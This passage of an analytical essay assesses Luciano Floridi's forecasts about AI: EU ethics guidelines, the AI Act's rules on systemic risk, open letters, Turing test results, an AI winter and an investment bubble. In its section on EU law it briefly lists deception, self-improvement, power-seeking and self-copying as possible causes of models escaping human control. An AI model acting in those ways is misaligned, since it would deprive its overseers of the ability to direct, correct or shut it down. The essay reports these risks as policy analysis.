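This is close to Floridi's own ordering, but it doesn't show that he persuaded the group to adopt it. The group issued the draft "without prejudice to the individual position of its members", so readers can't infer his view of a particular passage from the text.

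The draft's list of critical concerns included identifying people without their consent, AI that hides what it is, scoring of citizens by the state and lethal autonomous weapons. The list ended with "potential longer-term concerns", and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) gave the examples as artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The members wrote in the draft that they could not agree how serious the concerns were, and they asked the public for comments.

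The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, gave his account in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included autonomous weapons, social scoring and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger said industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". He called the result "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that it ignored long-term risks.

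That last complaint is a little unfair, because the final guidelines kept a short passage on long-term concerns. It recommends assessing them regularly, since their impact could be high and their development is uncertain. The examples moved to a footnote, which added superintelligence and said that many people consider the examples unrealistic.

In September 2026 Floridi told ISSNAF that he remembered the group spending its time on bias, accountability and data governance, and said, "Nobody needed a rogue superintelligence to fill the agenda." This may well be right about how the members spent most of their hours, but it leaves out a dispute over prohibitions. Metzinger wanted bans on both uncontrollable AI and social scoring, and he lost both arguments to people who wanted fewer prohibitions of any kind. That dispute fits badly with Floridi's idea that distant fears crowd out present harms.

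Floridi often tells readers to distrust people with a financial interest in AI. The same caution applies to his side of the debate. People from IBM, the internet company Naver and the technology trade association DigitalEurope helped write the AI4People report. All three organizations stand to lose if AI is underused, though that doesn't make the concern about underuse wrong.

### Loss of control enters EU law

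Floridi told ISSNAF that the group's guidelines became the ethical frame of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which came into force in August 2024. The Act's preamble gives this claim some support, since it cites the guidelines and their seven requirements. Much of the Act also deals with the risks he puts first. It bans social scoring and sets rules on data quality and human oversight for AI in areas such as hiring and credit.

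But the Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its provider must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The risks to consider, according to the preamble, include control problems "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

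The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act, is more explicit and names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-improvement and power-seeking among the possible causes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Act's duties bind providers whether or not they signed. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them, with fines, from 2 August 2026.

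A month before Floridi's remark about the agenda, the EU was due to start enforcing rules on something close to a rogue AI. The rules don't mention superintelligence or depend on its arrival, and a far less capable model could escape control, so he could support them without changing his forecast. But European AI policy can no longer leave out the risk of AI escaping control, if it ever could.

### The open letters

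In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, a third statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

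Floridi told his Brazilian interviewers that Musk was hypocritical to sign the pause letter, but he did not comment on what it proposed. It is not clear whether he signed any of the three or commented on the other two, though his views make a signature unlikely. He opposes slowing AI down, and told Fontevecchia that people should instead adopt it intelligently and critically.

His objection makes most sense against a general pause, which would also delay useful systems and so count as underuse. A ban limited to superintelligence should matter less to him, since he thinks nobody will build it. The pause letter also overlapped with his own programme more than its reputation suggests. It raised propaganda and job losses before it mentioned machines that might replace us, and it called for regulators, audits and liability for harm, all of which AI4People had recommended five years earlier.

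### Does the fear distract people?

Many others share Floridi's view that talk of future AI catastrophe distracts people from present risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public debate about risk, quotes the editors of Nature, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. For years, both sides argued with hardly any data on whether such talk is a distraction.

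*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) then tested it with three online survey experiments. The studies recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be, though not every study included all three questions.

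The frightening headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas that rating should have fallen if the distraction claim were right. The rating for immediate harms rose less in the third study, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

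One result gives Floridi some support. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. That is reasonable evidence against a big effect on public opinion, though it doesn't exclude a small one.

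The experiments are much weaker evidence about funding and legislation. A participant can give two risks a high score, but a research funder who spends a million euros on one problem cannot spend it on another, and parliaments have limited time. The experiments also measured what people thought after reading five headlines, not after years of alarming news. The published results concern AI's own immediate harms, whereas Floridi complained in 2015 that people forget famine and poverty.

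Existential risk took up some political time. *Big bang, low bar* describes discussions of it in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. To show that these discussions were a distraction, someone would have to show what officials would otherwise have done with the time. The AI Act shows that lawmakers can deal with both kinds of risk in a single law, but it can't settle whether existential risk was a distraction, because nobody knows what the Act would have contained without the chapter on systemic risk.

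### The fears he calls justified

On 10 November 2026, Italpress reported that the fears about AI Floridi considers real are who controls what, data, and environmental impact. None of them is new for him. AI4People had asked the EU to pay for AI that actively helps the environment, and privacy appeared in five of the six sets of principles it compared. It also noted that a small fraction of humanity was designing technology that was changing the lives of nearly everyone else.

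The fear about control is the broadest of the three, and people worried about superintelligence share it. Floridi means control by people and companies, and he is right that a few firms could do great harm with AI that works exactly as they intend. But if a company cannot reliably direct its model or shut it down, knowing who owns the model solves only part of a regulator's problem.

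## How have his predictions about AI turned out?

Floridi won the only bet he made that had a set date. His forecast of an AI winter failed, language models have overcome several of the weaknesses he listed in 2023, and nobody can yet say whether he is right about a financial bubble. These results show how well he has judged what is foreseeable, but they don't settle his main claim, that superintelligence will never arrive.

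### The plate of aubergine

On 16 July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said that many people in AI believed a computer would pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi replied in his 2015 essay that people with a financial stake in a technology are the last people one should ask whether it is possible. He offered to bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018, and said he would eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if one did. He wondered whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would accept the bet, each choosing a food they disliked.

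The bet had clear terms, and he won it. The organisers held three contests in that time and awarded only the bronze medal, which went each year to the most convincing program. They never awarded the gold. The bet was even safer than it looked, because the gold required a program that could also handle sound and images. A program that passed in typed conversation alone would have earned silver.

By 2022 Floridi was drawing a conclusion about AI in general from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours. He said Tay worked no better than a paper towel, soaking up whatever people fed it, and wrote that this was the state of AI "today and for any realistically foreseeable future". He gave the Loebner Prize and the Turing test as examples. He called the test a very low bar that no AI had ever cleared, and said that programs kept failing it with tricks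 from the 1960s. The Loebner contest had last run in 2019, so no program could have won it in 2022.

That forecast failed after three years. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the test with 284 people and reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. With the same instruction, Meta's LLaMa 3.1 was picked 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, was picked 23% of the time. Floridi had compared the Loebner programs to ELIZA, so the gap between ELIZA and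 GPT-4.5 is good evidence that the newer programs were not relying on ELIZA's tricks.

The result depends heavily on the set-up. Without the instruction to play a character, GPT-4.5 reached only 36%. Most interrogators made small talk, which had irritated Floridi when he was a Loebner judge, because a judge learns nothing from the answer to "do you like ice cream?" Experts with an hour would probably have caught GPT-4.5 more often, but Turing himself had written of an average interrogator and five minutes of questions.

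Floridi had already said that passing the Turing test was necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. In 2022 he compared it to a driving test, where failing shows that someone is not a safe driver but passing doesn't prove that they are.

This is fair, but a pass should still have changed his estimate. Suppose a thinking machine would always pass. If unthinking programs pass half the time, a pass doubles the odds that the machine thinks. If they nearly always pass, it hardly changes the odds. Floridi could now say that unthinking programs pass easily. But in 2022 he wrote as if they couldn't meet even this low standard, and on that assumption a pass is strong evidence of thinking.

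### The winter that was coming

In *AI and Its New Winter*, an editorial published on 29 February 2020, Floridi (2020) described the cycle of excitement and disappointment that AI had already been through in the late 1970s and around 1990. He first warns that winter always returns and "you better be ready". Later he writes "Now that a new AI winter is coming" and asks how people will receive whatever AI survives it. Both statements are unconditional, so this was a forecast, although he gave no date.

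The newspaper column he recalled for ISSNAF appeared the same month, in la Repubblica's weekly magazine. It argued that enthusiasts and prophets of doom make the same mistake. That argument is not a forecast, so only the editorial counts as a prediction here.

Floridi wrote that in an AI winter, "Investments become more discerning, and journalists stop writing about AI". Journalists kept writing about AI. Investment came closest to a winter in 2022, when private investment in AI fell by 26.7% to $91.9 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. This was the first yearly fall in a decade, but investment was still well above its 2020 level. ChatGPT came out that November, and in 2024 private investment rose by 44.5%.

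Floridi's forecast of an AI winter counts as a miss, since the largest boom in the history of AI followed, and anyone who acted on the forecast would have lost out. He wrote that winter "is coming" and cited three articles from 2019 that discussed an approaching one, so he evidently didn't mean some time in the 2030s. He could say that the winter is merely late, but an undated forecast that can always be called late can't be disproved, which is the fault he mocks in Singularitarian predictions.

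His prediction about law was more accurate. In the same editorial, he criticised commentators who insisted that regulation would never catch up with AI, and said that legislation was coming, "at least in the EU". The AI Act came into force four and a half years later.

### The weaknesses of 2023

In his 2023 editorial on ChatGPT, Floridi said that language models struggled with simple mathematics, missed trivial inferences, invented facts and references when they had no answer, and failed suddenly and completely. This was accurate at the time, but he allowed that developers might fix such faults, so it matters which faults persisted in later models.

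The weakness in mathematics did not last. In 2020 GPT-3 failed to solve x + 40000 = 100000. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came out the same month. A system that regularly missed trivial inferences within mathematics could not produce proofs like these.

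AI models did remain unreliable. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, with 544 questions that people find easy. They based the questions on ones that at least one model had already got wrong, then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

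Independent errors alone could explain a fall of that size. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right at each step will get five steps in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), and 100 in a row about 5% of the time. So a model can look almost perfect in a demonstration and still be a poor choice for a long job that nobody checks. This supports Floridi's warning against relying blindly on such systems.

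Language models may also invent facts because of how they are tested. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that gives that answer. If they are right, developers can reduce these errors by changing how they score answers, and the errors are weak evidence about whether a machine could understand anything.

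Floridi's idea of enveloping helps explain why machines could become so good at proofs while still getting easy questions wrong. The Unique Games and VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean does for a proof roughly what the closed box does for the dishwasher. A model can make many mistakes and discard them because the checker rejects anything that doesn't follow, but most work has no such checker.

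But Lean can only check an argument, which a person or machine must first come up with. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof contains a completely new construction. If enveloping covers that too, it excludes very little and no longer gives much reason to think that machines will stay confined to narrow domains.

These results also show that machine mathematics was nowhere near the flat part of the S-curve he described when he wrote in 2022 and 2023. He was right that growth can slow and stop, and nothing in 2026 shows that it won't. But test scores are a poor guide to where the flat part begins. They can't exceed 100%, so a graph of them must flatten near the top even if the models keep improving. Scores of 96% to 98% on easy questions therefore can't show that progress has ended.

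### The sixth bubble

In September 2024 Floridi published *Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble*. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the paper compares AI with five earlier bubbles: the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s and early 2000s, the telecom bubble of 1996 to 2002, the Chinese tech bubble of 2014 and 2015, the cryptocurrency bubble of 2011 to 2024, and the tech stock bubble of 2020 and 2021.

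He found five features in all of them and in AI: a technology that could change a lot, speculation that runs ahead of what it can do, investors who adopt new measures of value in place of profit, ordinary people who invest too, and regulators who lag behind. For AI, the new measures included the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable internal settings) and its benchmark scores. His main example was OpenAI, which investors valued at over $100 billion even though it had reportedly spent $8.5 billion on training and staff by July 2024 and was heading for a loss of perhaps $5 billion.

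According to the account of his paper in DirectIndustry's *Is Generative AI Just Another Tech Bubble* (2024), Floridi thought the bubble was bound to burst unless people changed their financial behaviour, which he considered improbable. He expected many companies to fail, but he did not think the burst would end the technology's long-term promise. He gave no date for the burst. He also expected AI to transform industry more slowly than investors hoped. He thought it would probably be quicker than electricity, which took about 30 years, but still "a matter of many years, not months".

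The comparison is useful, but it leaves out booms that did not end in a crash. Cloud computing was also a disruptive technology that developed faster than the law, and its investors mostly did well. To judge how well the five features predict a crash, we would need to know how often they appear in booms that don't end in one. The cryptocurrency example is also a problem because prices crashed and recovered several times. If a single bubble can last 13 years, a forecast that one will burst could take a very long time to be proved wrong.

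The AI bubble has kept growing so far. OpenAI's staff sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, five times the figure Floridi had found excessive, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion that month. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion for 2024 to more than $20 billion for 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. In September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Che cosa succede se scoppia la bolla dell’intelligenza artificiale* predicted that if the bubble burst, the damage would be more severe than after the dot-com crash, in Europe as well as the United States. Axios reported in November that the AI build-out had helped American growth reach an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter.

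This evidence shows that AI companies have more to sell than many of the dot-coms had. It doesn't refute Floridi, because prices rise in every bubble until it bursts. In *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector*, the economists Maghyereh and Awartani (2025) suggest that AI may have a firmer foundation than the dot-coms, but they also cite Floridi's paper on how the fear of missing out can inflate share prices.

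His forecast of a slow transformation looks better. In the third quarter of 2026, American output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is an ordinary increase, with no sign yet of a sudden leap.

Even a spectacular crash in AI share prices would not show that AI is weak, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect. If investors expect a company to earn $100 billion a year and it earns $40 billion, its shares will fall steeply even if its product works. A rival may also wipe out the company's profits by offering an equally good model more cheaply. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value in the dot-com crash, while internet use kept growing every year.

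A long boom would not show that superintelligence is near. Investors can make a fortune from software that does office work well, and some buy shares only because they hope to sell them at a higher price. *AI's double bubble trouble*, an article on the website of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, quotes Schmidt's defence of the people who fund AI: "These people are not stupid." They may not be, but clever investors lost money on the telecom cables of the 1990s. The chair of OpenAI has said that AI will transform the economy and that it is in a bubble, and these claims are compatible.

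Floridi observed this distinction in his 2024 paper but was less careful about the history. He wrote that AI's earlier winters had been "technological and scientific, not financial and economical". But governments cut research funding in the 1970s, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. His own 2020 definition of an AI winter had included investment.

On 10 November 2026 Floridi said in New York that the big technology companies had "sold too many promises", according to Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026). This is easy to accept as a comment on marketing, but his own forecasts underestimated AI. A reader who relied on them in 2022 would have been far more surprised by the next four years than one who believed a fair number of the companies' promises.

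### "I told you so"

Floridi judges his own predictions generously. In September 2026 he told ISSNAF that he had not changed his mind since the 2020 column, and he asked readers to forgive him "a loud 'I told you so'". He said that people who had announced the imminent end of work or promised a panacea owed everyone an apology. He had used almost the same words in the editorial of February 2020, which also contains an "I told you so" and a demand for apologies. He had therefore already claimed to be vindicated before GPT-3, ChatGPT and nearly all the evidence appeared.

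His prediction about work has held up, at least for now. He pointed out to ISSNAF that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs and at first mainly cited AI, then said that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts. The cuts came to roughly 10% of its office staff but under 2% of all its employees. One company's cuts don't show what AI will do to employment, but the end of work was clearly not imminent in 2020. He was also right about Schmidt's five-year timeframe and about European law.

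Floridi has not predicted the pace of AI progress well. He told ISSNAF that "Predictions that carry dates can be checked", but he has dated only one of his own. His undated forecast of an AI winter failed by any reasonable reading, and so did his view of what was realistically foreseeable in 2022.

It is too early to say who was right about superintelligence. No machine yet surpasses people at all intellectual work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the singularity, predicted true AI for 2029, and Floridi made fun of the date because it falls just after Kurzweil's eightieth birthday. That forecast still has about three years to run. Floridi's "not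 now" has held up so far, but events could only disprove, not confirm, his claim that true AI is not going to happen.

| Claim | What would count against it | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: no program will win the Loebner gold medal before 16 July 2018 | A gold medal by that date | Right |
| 2020: "a new AI winter is coming" | Investment and press interest keep growing | Wrong |
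| 2022: AI will stay as it is for "any realistically foreseeable future" | A program passes the Turing test | Wrong within three years |
| 2023: language models fail at simple mathematics and inference, invent facts and break down suddenly | Later models overcome these faults | True then; now outdated on mathematics, but models remain unreliable |
| 2024: the AI bubble will burst | No date given, so only a long period without a crash | Undecided |
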